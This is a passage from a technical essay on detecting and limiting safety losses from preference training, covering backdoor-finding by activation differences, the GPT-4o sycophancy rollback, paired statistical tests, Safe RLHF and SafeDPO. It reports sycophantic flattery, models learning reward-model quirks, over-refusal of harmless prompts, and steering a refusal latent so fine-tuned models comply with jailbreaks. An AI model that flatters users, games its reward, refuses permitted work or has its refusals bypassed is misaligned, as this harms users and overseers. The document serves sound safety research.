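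Another option is to remove what the two models share. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between two models' activations. The autoencoder isolated a planted backdoor (hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off) better than a crosscoder did. The paper's explanation is that a crosscoder's input is mostly the meaning of the text, whereas subtraction removes most of that meaning and leaves the change. Both methods would be natural to try on the chat model and its DPO or SimPO copy, without going through the base model.

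### How later methods check for false differences

A method designed to find small differences may also find ones that don't exist. Kassem and colleagues tested for this by comparing two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. On a scale where 0.5 means a latent is equally strong in both models, every latent they had reserved for differences between the models fell between 0.492 and 0.506, so none looked exclusive to one model.

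Boughorbel and colleagues could run a similar check on Gemma 2 by training the crosscoder for the base and chat models again from a different random start, relabelling its latents and counting the safety ones. If the count fell from 18 to 16 with no change in the models, variation in training and labelling would be enough to explain the DPO result.

Some variation of this kind seems likely. When Jiralerspong and Bricken repeated their comparison of Llama and Qwen with different random starts, they found a general feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in all three runs, but some more specific features in only two.

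Their version of the crosscoder reserves part of the dictionary for each model, so that a latent in one model's section can't help rebuild the other's activations. In an artificial test with known answers, it found more of the true differences than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false ones too. They consider this acceptable for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than investigating a harmless one. They also warn that the method can work poorly for comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version, which is the comparison the Gemma 2 study had to rely on.

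Most of the features that Jiralerspong and Bricken's method marked as exclusive didn't correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, so they recommend using the method to screen for candidates and then testing each one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, takes the same view and warns that false differences may persist even with BatchTopK.

The usual test is steering, in which researchers add a feature's vector to the model's activations, or subtract it, while the model generates text. Jiralerspong and Bricken did this with a feature in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that seemed to concern copyright. Subtracting it stopped the model from refusing requests for copyrighted text, and adding it made the model refuse, on copyright grounds, to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

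Kassem and colleagues steered the top three candidate latents for each of their models and found that in most cases only the first had a systematic effect. A count of about 100 unsteered latents could therefore include many that have little effect.

Kassem and colleagues also found a latent that controls refusals more generally, in models that fine-tuning had made harmful. Subtracting it made the models comply with harmful requests, including jailbreaks, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. If DPO had weakened such a latent in Gemma, that would be much stronger evidence of a loss of safety than a change in the number of latents with safety labels.

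## Breaking down a behaviour change from a model's answers

Crosscoders need a model's activations, but anyone who can send prompts to two versions of a model can compare their answers. Developers do this before a release, usually with a fixed set of tests and a trial on some real users. OpenAI did both for an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 and got good results. It released the update but started withdrawing it three days later because the model had become too sycophantic.

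### The GPT-4o update

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes, including fresher data, different handling of the model's memory of past chats, and an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

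For example, suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer one point above a flattering one, while user ratings score the flattering answer two points higher. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the honest answer comes out 0.4 points ahead. If the weights shift to 60% and 40%, the flattering answer comes out 0.2 points ahead, even though the scores from each signal are the same.

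OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't publish an experiment that separates the effects of the changes. OpenAI's earlier, shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The combined model also did well on the offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts about subjects such as maths, coding and personality. Users also seemed to like it in the A/B test, which gives a small group the new model and compares their reactions with those of other users. But the A/B metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training. A good result was therefore partly expected, and it was little evidence that the users were right to be pleased.

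The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. The company released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called that the wrong decision.

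OpenAI's account doesn't mention any change in refusals of harmful requests. None of the release tests measured the kind of behaviour that got worse, so reading the scores more carefully wouldn't have revealed the problem.

### What OpenAI reports by category

After the rollback, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that problems with personality, reliability, hallucination or deception could now block a release, even if the evidence was only testers' impressions and the A/B results were good.

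OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported the first results for sycophancy after a major release. On a scale where lower is better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and its successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the tests relied on a similar scorer, some of the improvement could come from the model learning which answers that scorer rates well.

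The same card reports safety results by type of request. Compared with GPT-4o, gpt-5-main handled requests for illicit advice, both violent and non-violent, significantly better. It did significantly worse on threatening hate and sexual exploitation, though OpenAI's reviewers judged the bad answers on sexual exploitation to be low in severity. A single overall safety score could have shown almost no change. The two models differ in much more than preference training, so this comparison can't show what caused either shift.

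A later update was closer to a deliberate change of style. In August 2026, OpenAI optimised a version of GPT-5.6 Sol for everyday chats. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI drops ChatGPT text chat limits for free users* (2026), the company wanted more focused answers and less unnecessary formatting. In the system card for that update, OpenAI reports no statistically significant difference from the previous ChatGPT model in any category of disallowed content except gore and sexual content. The new version presumably did worse in those two categories, since OpenAI added a separate filter for sexual content. Here too, the previous model was a different one (GPT-5.5 Instant), so the new style may not have contributed to these differences.

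The number of categories has also grown. An October 2025 addendum from OpenAI compared two versions of ChatGPT's default model on new tests, including one for emotional reliance on the chatbot. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) had separate sections on topics including users under 18, jailbreaks, mental health, hallucinations and deceiving users.

### How an average hides a loss

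Suppose a developer scores a model in five categories before and after preference training. Four of them, such as clarity, tone, formatting and instruction following, rise by 4 points each, and safety falls by 10. The average still goes up:

$$\frac{4 + 4 + 4 + 4 - 10}{5} = 1.2$$

The average would still have risen slightly if safety had fallen by 15 points. Adding more categories that improve hides the drop in safety even further. With nine categories up 4 points and safety down 10, the average rises by 2.6. If the safety score is the share of harmful requests that the model handles safely, a fall from 95% to 85% means that unsafe answers have tripled, from 5% to 15%.

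An A/B test averages over users' conversations, and few of those contain a harmful request. If one in 200 does, the same fall from 95% to 85% changes the outcome of one conversation in 2,000. The user in that conversation probably got what they asked for and may well click thumbs-up.

Giving safety more weight in the average doesn't solve the problem, because a large enough gain elsewhere can still offset a safety loss. A developer can avoid this by reporting each category separately and deciding in advance how large a safety loss would block the release, regardless of the other scores.

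### The same prompts, with separate scores

As in the OLMo 3 audit, the comparison should be between the checkpoints from just before and just after preference training. Both should answer the same prompts with the same system prompt and sampling settings, and the same judge should score the answers without being told which model wrote them. Several answers per prompt are better than one because answers vary by chance.

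Scores for harmful and harmless requests should stay separate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones and reports that Astra beat the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models on both.

The developer should also score style separately from compliance. One judge can measure the rate of unsafe answers, and another can record length, formatting and warmth. If training has only replaced curt refusals with kind ones, the style scores will change but the rate of unsafe answers won't.

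Length needs particular care because longer answers have more chances to earn points. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, OpenAI subtracts 2.99 points for every 500 characters above an average length of 2,000, and adds points at the same rate for shorter answers. Before this adjustment, GPT-5.5 scored 58.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 55.6, but GPT-5.5's answers were about 550 characters longer. After the adjustment, GPT-5.6 Sol leads 57.0 to 56.5. Nobody can say exactly what an extra paragraph is worth, so it's sensible to publish both scores, as OpenAI does.

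A change of style can also look like a loss of ability. In a study of length-normalised DPO, Yuan found a 30-point drop on one task and nearly reported a second drop that was a scoring error. Partway through training, measured accuracy at extracting details from financial filings fell to 61.6% because the model had started writing "1" where the answer key had "Item 1". With a scorer that accepted both forms, accuracy was 98.8%. Refusal detectors that search for stock phrases have the same weakness, since a model that stops saying "I'm sorry" may still be refusing.

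### Paired tests and sample size

Because both checkpoints answer the same prompts, one can look at what happened to each prompt instead of comparing two totals. In this invented example, the refusal rate on 500 harmful prompts falls from 95% to 92%:

| | Refuses after training | Complies after training |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused before training** | 455 | 20 |
| **Complied before training** | 5 | 20 |

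A standard unpaired test compares only the totals, 475 refusals before training and 460 after, and gives $p \approx 0.054$, just above the usual threshold for significance. McNemar's test, which is designed for paired data, uses only the 25 prompts on which the model's behaviour changed. If training had no overall effect, these prompts should be about equally likely to change in either direction, and a split at least as uneven as 20 to 5 would happen by chance only about 0.4% of the time. Matching the prompts therefore gives much stronger evidence of a loss.

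The number of prompts matters as much as the choice of test. For an unpaired comparison of two rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the approximate number of prompts needed for each model is

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\text{power}})^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

Here $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% level, and $z_{\text{power}}$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size. For a fall from 95% to 92%, this gives

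$$n \approx \frac{7.85 \times (0.0475 + 0.0736)}{0.03^2} \approx 1{,}050$$

Many safety tests are smaller than that. An unpaired test on 436 prompts, the number the OLMo 3 audit took from SORRY-Bench, would detect this fall only about 44% of the time. With 100 prompts, the refusal rate would have to drop to about 83% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Pairing can greatly reduce the number of prompts needed. If the model changes its behaviour on 5% of prompts, as in the table, about 430 prompts are enough. The reduction depends on the two checkpoints mostly agreeing. If their refusals were unrelated, they would differ on about 12% of prompts and pairing would not reduce the number at all. Pairing should help with neighbouring checkpoints of one model, especially if the developer averages several answers to each prompt.

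When a model gives ten answers to each of 50 prompts, the answers to the same prompt tend to be similar. A test that treats all 500 answers as independent will therefore understate the uncertainty. The usual solution is to average the results for each prompt first and then calculate the uncertainty across prompts.

### Correcting for many categories

A breakdown involves many tests, and some may look significant by luck. If training changed nothing and a developer tests 12 independent categories at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{12}$, or about 46%.

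The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. With 12 categories, the threshold falls from 0.05 to 0.0042, so the paired result above ($p$ of about 0.0041) would only just pass. Holm's method gives the same protection and misses fewer real changes. It compares the smallest $p$-value with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11, and so on, and stops at the first $p$-value above its threshold.

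The correction increases the number of prompts needed. At the stricter threshold, an unpaired comparison needs about 1,850 prompts per model in every category to detect a fall from 95% to 92%. A developer who can't run that many could choose one main safety measure before looking at the data, test it at the full 5% level, and use the breakdown to find possible problems to retest on new prompts. This seems a reasonable compromise for safety, because missing a real loss usually does more harm than checking a false one.

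### Showing that nothing changed

A test may find no significant difference between two models just because the test is too small, so that result alone doesn't show that the models are equally safe. To support a claim of "no change", a developer has to say how large a change would matter and then show that the real change is smaller.

In the standard method, called two one-sided tests, the developer picks a margin $\delta$ and tests whether the data rule out both a fall and a rise of $\delta$ or more. At the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval for the change lies between $-\delta$ and $+\delta$.

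Yuan used this method and fixed the plan before the main experiment. The margin was 5 percentage points, or 8 of the 160 items in each task. Yuan trained the model eight times with different random seeds and calculated one interval across the training runs and another across the test items. A task counted as unchanged only if both intervals and at least seven of the eight runs were within the margin.

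| Task | Change (points) | Interval across runs | Interval across items | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details | −0.55 | −2.07 to 0.98 | −1.80 to 0.86 | Equivalent |
| Writing tool calls | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Equivalence not shown |
| Sorting queries | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | Not equivalent |

The results on the tool-call task show why two kinds of interval are useful. Judging by the variation across runs, the loss looks safely smaller than 5 points. But a few items accounted for most of the errors, so a different set of items might have produced a larger loss. Under the plan, Yuan couldn't call this task preserved, though an average loss of 3.5 points could easily have passed for minor.

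Preregistration makes it harder to choose a margin or scoring rule that gives a convenient answer. That protection was incomplete here because Yuan had already seen results for two of the eight seeds, and the dates on the plan come from a private repository that became public only in October 2026. Yuan discloses both facts, and the verdicts are the same without those two seeds.

A 5-point margin would be too wide for refusals. A model whose refusal rate fell from 95% to 91% would give unsafe answers almost twice as often, yet it would count as equivalent in a large enough test. A margin of 1 or 2 points makes more sense, and the test can be one-sided because a rise in refusals of harmful requests is an improvement. If both checkpoints refuse 95% of harmful requests, ruling out a 2-point fall takes about 1,470 prompts per model without pairing.

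OpenAI's statement about its August 2026 update is of the weaker kind, because it calls the new model comparable to the old one wherever it found no significant difference. That may mean little if the test sets are small, and at least one may be. In a table of category scores from OpenAI, the six scores for extremism are all 0.943, 0.925 or 0.906, which are exactly what 50, 49 or 48 safe answers out of 53 would give. The real set could be a multiple of that size, but with 53 prompts, an unpaired test would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 95% only if the new score were about 77% or lower.

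### Letting a language model propose the differences

These methods require someone to choose the categories in advance. Sycophancy wasn't among OpenAI's categories in April 2025, so better statistics wouldn't have helped detect it. An alternative is to give a language model pairs of answers from the two versions and ask it how the answers differ.

*Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tests a method of this kind. The two models being compared answer the same 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. For each prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash lists the differences between the two answers. The researchers group similar differences together, and Gemini summarises each group as a claim such as "provides short and concise answers". The researchers keep a group only if at least 65% of its differences attribute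 the behaviour to the same model.

They compared this with a method based on a sparse autoencoder, like the one Movva and colleagues used on preference data. They ran both sets of answers through a separate "reader" model, Llama 3.3 70B, and used the autoencoder to extract features from its activations. The proposed differences are the features that appear much more often for one model's answers than for the other's. Neither method needs access to the internals of the models being compared.

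A judge then checks every claim on 500 new prompts. The *frequency* of a claim is how often the judge sees the behaviour differ between the two answers. Its *accuracy* is how often, in those cases, the behaviour is stronger in the model that the claim names. Earlier work combined the two into one score:

$$\text{score} = \text{frequency} \times (2 \times \text{accuracy} - 1)$$

By this measure, a difference that appears on 10% of prompts and always points to the right model scores 0.1, the same as one that appears on every prompt but points to the right model only 55% of the time. Kempf and colleagues report how often a difference appears separately from how often it points to the right model, because the first difference could be a serious safety problem while the second is barely better than a coin toss at telling the models apart.

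Their first test used a copy of Qwen2.5 7B that other researchers had made harmful by training it on risky financial advice. Both methods detected the harmful advice. The language model's version of the claim was 100% accurate but had a frequency of only 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts. The language model method, but not the autoencoder method, also detected that the retrained model's answers were far shorter, averaging 68 tokens compared with 496.

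The second, harder test used a copy of the Gemma 2 9B chat model that researchers had trained to assume, without saying so, that the user is a woman. Neither method found this. Both instead reported side effects of the training, such as shorter answers and repetition. Kempf and colleagues confirmed that the model did make the assumption when someone asked, for example, what to wear to a wedding. But only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts seemed likely to bring it out, and even on those the retrained model assumed a female user no more often than the original did. The behaviour therefore hardly appeared in the answers available to the methods.

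### What changed in Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite

The third test is the closest to the problem a developer faces, because nobody had deliberately introduced a difference between the models. Kempf and colleagues compared the stable version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview version from September 2025. Both methods showed that the preview used more tables and headings, while the stable version wrote in a more continuous, conversational style. Google hadn't documented these changes.

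The researchers confirmed two of these claims by counting. Tables appeared in 0.7% of the stable version's answers and 13.9% of the preview's, and typeset equations rose from 5.2% to 11.1%. The judge had estimated the frequency of the table claim at 11.4%, which was about right, at least for a behaviour this easy to see.

Other claims were less reliable. The claim that the preview organised its answers with headings and distinct sections applied to 87% of the prompts but identified the right model only 70% of the time. The language model's claims about Gemini averaged 63% accuracy, and the autoencoder's averaged 72%. In the two tests with deliberately retrained models, both averages were above 87%. Checkpoints from before and after a preference stage probably resemble the Gemini pair more than they resemble those retrained models, so developers should expect many of the proposed differences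 to be weak.

The two methods were about equally accurate overall, but the language model described behaviour at a more useful level. It reported that the preview "uses tables", while the autoencoder reported more pipe and hyphen characters. The researchers also looked for the points in an answer where the two models' predictions disagreed most. They mainly found formatting differences, such as one Gemini version using headings where the other used bold type.

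A list like this gives a good account of how preference training changes a model's style, but very little information about how it changes safety behaviour. Neither method detected a change in refusals, but the prompts were ordinary conversations and the test wasn't designed to find one.

### What each approach misses

Fixed categories miss behaviour that nobody thought to measure, and they can also stop being informative. OpenAI wrote in the GPT-5 card that its recent models handled its older test of disallowed content almost perfectly, so the test no longer gave a useful signal of small changes. OpenAI built the harder replacement around cases that earlier models had handled badly, so its error rates don't show how often a problem arises in normal use. OpenAI addresses this in its GPT-5.1 card by also measuring how common some problems are in live conversations.

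Open-ended comparison can miss a loss of safety because harmful requests are rare in everyday chat. Suppose 20 of 1,000 everyday prompts are harmful. If the refusal rate on those 20 falls from 95% to 92%, the expected number of refusals drops by less than one, which is too small a change for a method that looks for recurring patterns. A developer could run the comparison on a set of harmful prompts instead, but this requires knowing in advance that refusals are worth examining.

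Comparing single answers also misses anything that builds up over a conversation, like the sycophancy in PRISM-X, and it can't find a behaviour that never appears in the answers. Crosscoders might detect such a behaviour, although their results need a behavioural test too.

The judge also makes errors. While investigating the Gemma result, Kempf and colleagues found two travel articles that both advised modest dress, "especially for women". The judge labelled one as assuming a female reader but not the other. Their evaluation also scores only the differences a method proposes, so it doesn't measure how many real ones the method missed. Kempf and colleagues don't consider these methods ready to serve as a safety audit on their own.

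The two approaches work better together. Open-ended comparison can suggest that a new version flatters people more, or gives harmful advice on a few unrelated questions. The developer can then write matched prompts aimed at that behaviour, test both checkpoints on them with a set margin, and keep the test for later releases. Nobody has shown that this would have stopped the GPT-4o update. But the excessive agreement appeared in ordinary conversations, where this method works best, and some testers had already noticed that something seemed wrong but had no measurement to compare with the good A/B results.

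## Training with separate signals for helpfulness and safety

When a test shows that preference training has weakened a model's refusals, a developer can replace the single preference label with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. A single label doesn't record whether an answer won for its style, its usefulness or its safety. Relabelling unsafe votes, as Movva and colleagues did, corrects some of the worst pairs but still leaves each pair with only one label.

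Having two signals doesn't guarantee a better model. A developer can always raise a safety score by making the model refuse more, and in Plaut's experiments the models that gained more in safety tended to lose more in helpfulness. A new design reduces this trade-off only if it improves one measure without worsening the other.

### Safe RLHF

Meta's Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023, used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) object that developers who combine such models have to set the balance between them by hand. Their method adjusts the balance during training.

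*BeaverTails* (2023) introduced a way of labelling answers separately for helpfulness and safety. Crowdworkers mark an answer as safe only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then rank pairs of answers twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. When the user asks how to become a serial killer, a thorough, well-organised answer ranks above a refusal on helpfulness but below it on harmlessness. Raters agreed 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they had to give one overall preference. The paper also reports that a helpfulness model's scores were not significantly correlated with the safety labels, so the two labels carry different information.

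The helpfulness rankings train an ordinary reward model, $R$. The harmlessness rankings train a cost model, $C$, with a longer loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(C(y_w) - C(y_l)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_w\, C(y_w)\big) + \log \sigma\big(s_l\, C(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

In this formula $y_w$ is the *more harmful* answer, and $s$ is $+1$ for an answer marked unsafe and $-1$ for one marked safe. The first term trains the model to score the more harmful answer higher. The other two push the scores of unsafe answers above zero and those of safe answers below it. An ordinary reward model has no such threshold, because comparisons give information only about the differences between scores.

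With a dividing line, developers can state safety as a limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] + d \le 0$$

A larger $d$ makes the limit stricter. To enforce it, the algorithm trains the model on $R - \lambda C$, raising the multiplier $\lambda$ when the average cost is over the limit and lowering it when the cost is under. Suppose a harmful answer has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, while a safe one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the harmful answer scores higher, by 2 to 1.5. If the model gives many such harmful answers, $\lambda$ rises, and at $\lambda = 1$ the safe answer scores higher, by 2 to 1.

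Dai and colleagues put Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, through three rounds of this training, adding new adversarial prompts from the second round on. Human labellers marked 53.08% of the original model's answers as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Human raters also preferred the final model's answers, by margins equivalent to winning about 89% of comparisons on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness. The test set included some prompts from the same adversarial exercises that supplied training prompts, so it probably makes the final model look somewhat better than it is.

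The comparison with fixed weights is the more useful evidence. The researchers trained seven models on $R - \nu C$, with $\nu$ between 0.01 and 100. High and low weights each heavily favoured one goal to the detriment of the other. Even the middle values of 1 and 2 did worse than the adjustable multiplier in GPT-4's evaluations. Ordinary RLHF with a single label, on answers from the first round, improved helpfulness but brought a much smaller gain in harmlessness. By these measures, Safe RLHF reduced the trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

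However, the limit applies only to the average cost. If 90% of answers have a cost of −3 and 10% have a cost of 15, the average is −1.2, which satisfies a limit of zero even though one answer in ten is very harmful. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes later methods with stricter constraints. One requires high confidence that the model meets the limit, and another constrains the whole distribution of costs.

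A model can also learn the quirks of the two scoring models. In *SafeDPO*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) retrained a Safe RLHF model and scored it with public models nearly identical to the ones used in its training. It scored 10 out of 10 for helpfulness, compared with 1.3 for their own method. That lead disappeared when they used judges that were more independent of the training models.

### SafeDPO

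Kim and colleagues wanted a limit on every answer instead of the average, and they wanted it without a cost model or reinforcement learning. In theory, one can give every unsafe answer a reward of minus infinity, and the ideal model then never produces one. In any comparison between a safe answer and an unsafe one, the safe answer has to win. The constraint therefore becomes a rule for editing ordinary helpfulness pairs before DPO:

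- If the chosen answer is safe, keep the pair.
- If the chosen answer is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, swap them.
- If both are unsafe, discard the pair.

In the invented pair about reading a partner's messages, the warm answer that offers monitoring software would become the rejected one. When both answers are safe, the pair keeps its original label, so the model can still learn which is more useful.

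The loss is DPO's with one extra term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SafeDPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)] - (u_l - u_w)\,\Delta\big)\Big]$$

As before, $h$ is the log of the new model's probability for an answer divided by the reference model's, and $u$ is 1 for an unsafe answer and 0 for a safe one. The margin $\Delta$ only matters when a safe answer is compared with an unsafe one, where it makes the model push their values of $h$ further apart. Kim and colleagues prove that the margin doesn't change the ideal solution, but in practice a margin of 50 made the model less helpful.

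The SafeDPO experiments used a 7-billion-parameter Alpaca model and the PKU-SafeRLHF data. On a helpfulness scale where the starting model scores 0 and DPO on helpfulness labels scores 10, SafeDPO scored 4.9, and 97% of its answers were safe. DPO on the harmlessness labels did worse on both measures, scoring 1.0 for helpfulness with 77% of answers safe. Deleting the pairs whose chosen answer was unsafe gave a helpfulness score of 9.0, but only about half of the answers were safe, so the model apparently needs training pairs in which an unsafe answer is rejected.

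XSTest, with its 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones, gives a less flattering picture:

| Method | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts answered safely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, helpfulness labels | 0 | 14.5 |
| DPO, unsafe winners deleted | 0.4 | 26.5 |
| DPO, harmlessness labels | 4.0 | 81.5 |
| Safe RLHF | 3.2 | 84.5 |
| SafeDPO | 12.4 | 100 |

SafeDPO gave 31 fewer harmful answers than Safe RLHF but 23 more unnecessary refusals, some of them partial. This is a different balance between the two types of error, though one many developers would accept. Safe RLHF's small lead over DPO with harmlessness labels could be due to chance.

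Kim and colleagues also had five people label two answers from each model to each of 100 test questions. The raters called 43% of the starting model's answers safe and 87% helpful. For both Safe RLHF and SafeDPO, they called about 93–94% safe and 50% helpful. Much of the lost helpfulness was probably help that a model shouldn't give, because the raters had instructions to ignore safety when judging helpfulness. An answer explaining how to abuse a pet without getting caught could therefore count as helpful. These instructions may also explain why the result seems to contradict Dai and colleagues' finding that helpfulness rose.

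SafeDPO depends on accurate safety labels, and its yes-or-no labels don't distinguish a slightly risky answer from a catastrophic one. SafeDPO also keeps pairs of two similar refusals, and training on these pairs can make the model less likely to refuse. Adding the filter that Razin and colleagues developed for such pairs might help.

### Removing style from the reward

If a reward model overvalues length or formatting, developers can try to remove that preference directly. Most research on this tests whether the bias is gone, and very little tests how the correction changes the language model's responses to harmful requests.

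The simplest correction subtracts a penalty for length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a leading open reward model and the corrected reward

$$\tilde r = r - \lambda\,\frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

As $\lambda$ went from 0 to 8, the average answer shrank from 204 tokens to 170, as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. The same training without the penalty caused neither the rise in confidence nor the drop in accuracy. The likely explanation is that a model trained to be brief drops its hedges, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher.

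The same substitution could affect safety. Refusals are often short, so a length penalty might favour them, and it might also favour flattery. Lamparth and colleagues studied 14,375 answers to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. The answers that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. In their training experiment, sycophancy didn't change significantly, and they didn't report results on harmful requests.

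They also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction works or just moves the problem to another trait. The outcome depends on which answers the language model gives before optimisation, and the fixed set doesn't include that information. Testing a correction requires optimising a model against the corrected reward and measuring several traits in its output. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found that none had enough reported evidence to show that it had worked.

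Another approach uses pairs of answers that differ only in style. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 500 answers in Markdown, then strip out the markup without changing the words. They used a sparse autoencoder to find which internal features of a reward model responded consistently to the difference, and set the ten strongest to zero whenever the reward model scored an answer.

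On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, this raised accuracy by an average of 7.3 points on questions where the wrong answer has the better formatting. Accuracy fell by 5.1 points where the right answer has the better formatting. Part of this drop is expected, because the corrected model relies less on formatting. The method also corrected for politeness. Adding a few polite phrases to the wrong answers cut one reward model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and the correction raised it to 66.0%.

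When Sun and colleagues corrected reward scores for a preference for headings, accuracy on RM-Bench's safety questions fell slightly in all six of the main reward models, by 0.8 points on average. This suggests that the preference can be removed without making a reward model much worse at recognising harmful answers. The researchers didn't train a chatbot with the corrected scores.

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried something simpler. They averaged a reward model's activations over verbose answers and over concise ones, and took the direction $p$ (scaled to length 1) from one average to the other. They then removed that direction from every activation $h$:

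$$h' = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

This reduced biases about length and expressions of uncertainty, but it didn't fix sycophancy. The five reward models tested favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, even on questions they could answer correctly. Removing an "agreement" direction also reduced agreement with users who were right. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 hardly changed, but that average combines safety with five other skills, so it could hide a loss on safety.

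A reward model that adds up scores for named behaviours makes such biases easier to find. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), one such model gave sycophancy a positive weight when fitted to a Gemma model's preferences, although the written principles behind those preferences discouraged it. Because the researchers could see this weight, they could change it to a penalty, and the reward model's ratings then depended much less on whether users said they liked the text. The agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues propose has a similar aim.

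*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) is more directly about safety. It took harmlessness comparisons from HH-RLHF that reward models had judged correctly, then reversed those judgements by adding a sentence to the worse answer that called it helpful and safe, and a warning to the better answer. For one 8-billion-parameter reward model, a correction based on internal features restored the right order in 81% of these reversed pairs, but in only about 21% of pairs reversed by paraphrasing. This still tests only the reward model, so nobody knows whether a chatbot trained with the corrected version would refuse more reliably.

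### Protecting safety in later training

Later training can undo a model's safety training. An obvious safeguard is to mix some safety examples into the later data, as the OLMo 3 developers did. In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared this method with others and found it surprisingly weak.

In their first experiment, they trained Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice. Such training can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects too. They wanted the model to learn the bad advice, as a stand-in for any narrow skill, while still behaving well elsewhere. To preserve that good behaviour, each method could use only about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

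Mixing these examples into the training data slightly reduced good behaviour on general questions. Giving them more weight helped, but then the model learned less of the task. DPO on pairs of good and bad answers, alongside the task training, gave a better combination of good behaviour and task learning. So did a Kullback–Leibler penalty for drifting from the original model on the 300 examples. Ordinary RLHF applies its drift penalty to the training prompts, whereas this one applies to prompts chosen because the model's behaviour on them should stay the same.

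The difference likely arises because an example shows one acceptable answer, which a model can memorise. The penalty compares the model's probabilities for each possible next word with the original model's, which preserves more of the original behaviour. The penalty reduced the trade-off between protecting behaviour and learning the task, but every method that protected behaviour better still taught the model less of the task at some point.

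The second experiment trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on arithmetic problems where any answer the user proposed was correct. The model got better at arithmetic, but it also started confirming wrong answers, including ones about medicine and capital cities. The protective data were corrections of users' mistakes about capitals. The method with the best result removed the part of each update that would have affected those corrections. The intervals across six training runs were wide, so the ranking of methods is uncertain.

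The protective examples also had to resemble the behaviour at risk. Only arithmetic corrections prevented sycophancy on the arithmetic problems the model had trained on. If this holds for refusals, safety examples about weapons may not preserve a model's refusals of requests about fraud. Azarbal and colleagues didn't test refusals. Both of their datasets also had an obvious flaw, so the results may differ for ordinary preference data.

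### Rules for how to refuse

When refusals are cold, preference training that rewards warmth also rewards compliance. Developers can address this risk by specifying how a refusal should sound. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, by Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), describes the company's earlier rule-based rewards, which break a safety policy into clauses and give feedback on each. In a hypothetical version, a reply to a harmful request might earn one point for declining, another for not lecturing the user and a third for suggesting something safe. A reply that complied would lose the first point, however polite it was.

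Rules like these separate whether a model refuses from how it refuses, so a developer can change one without the other. *ALTSTEER* (2026) aims for the same separation but works on a finished model, making its refusals more explanatory and constructive while trying not to change which requests it refuses.

### Safe completions

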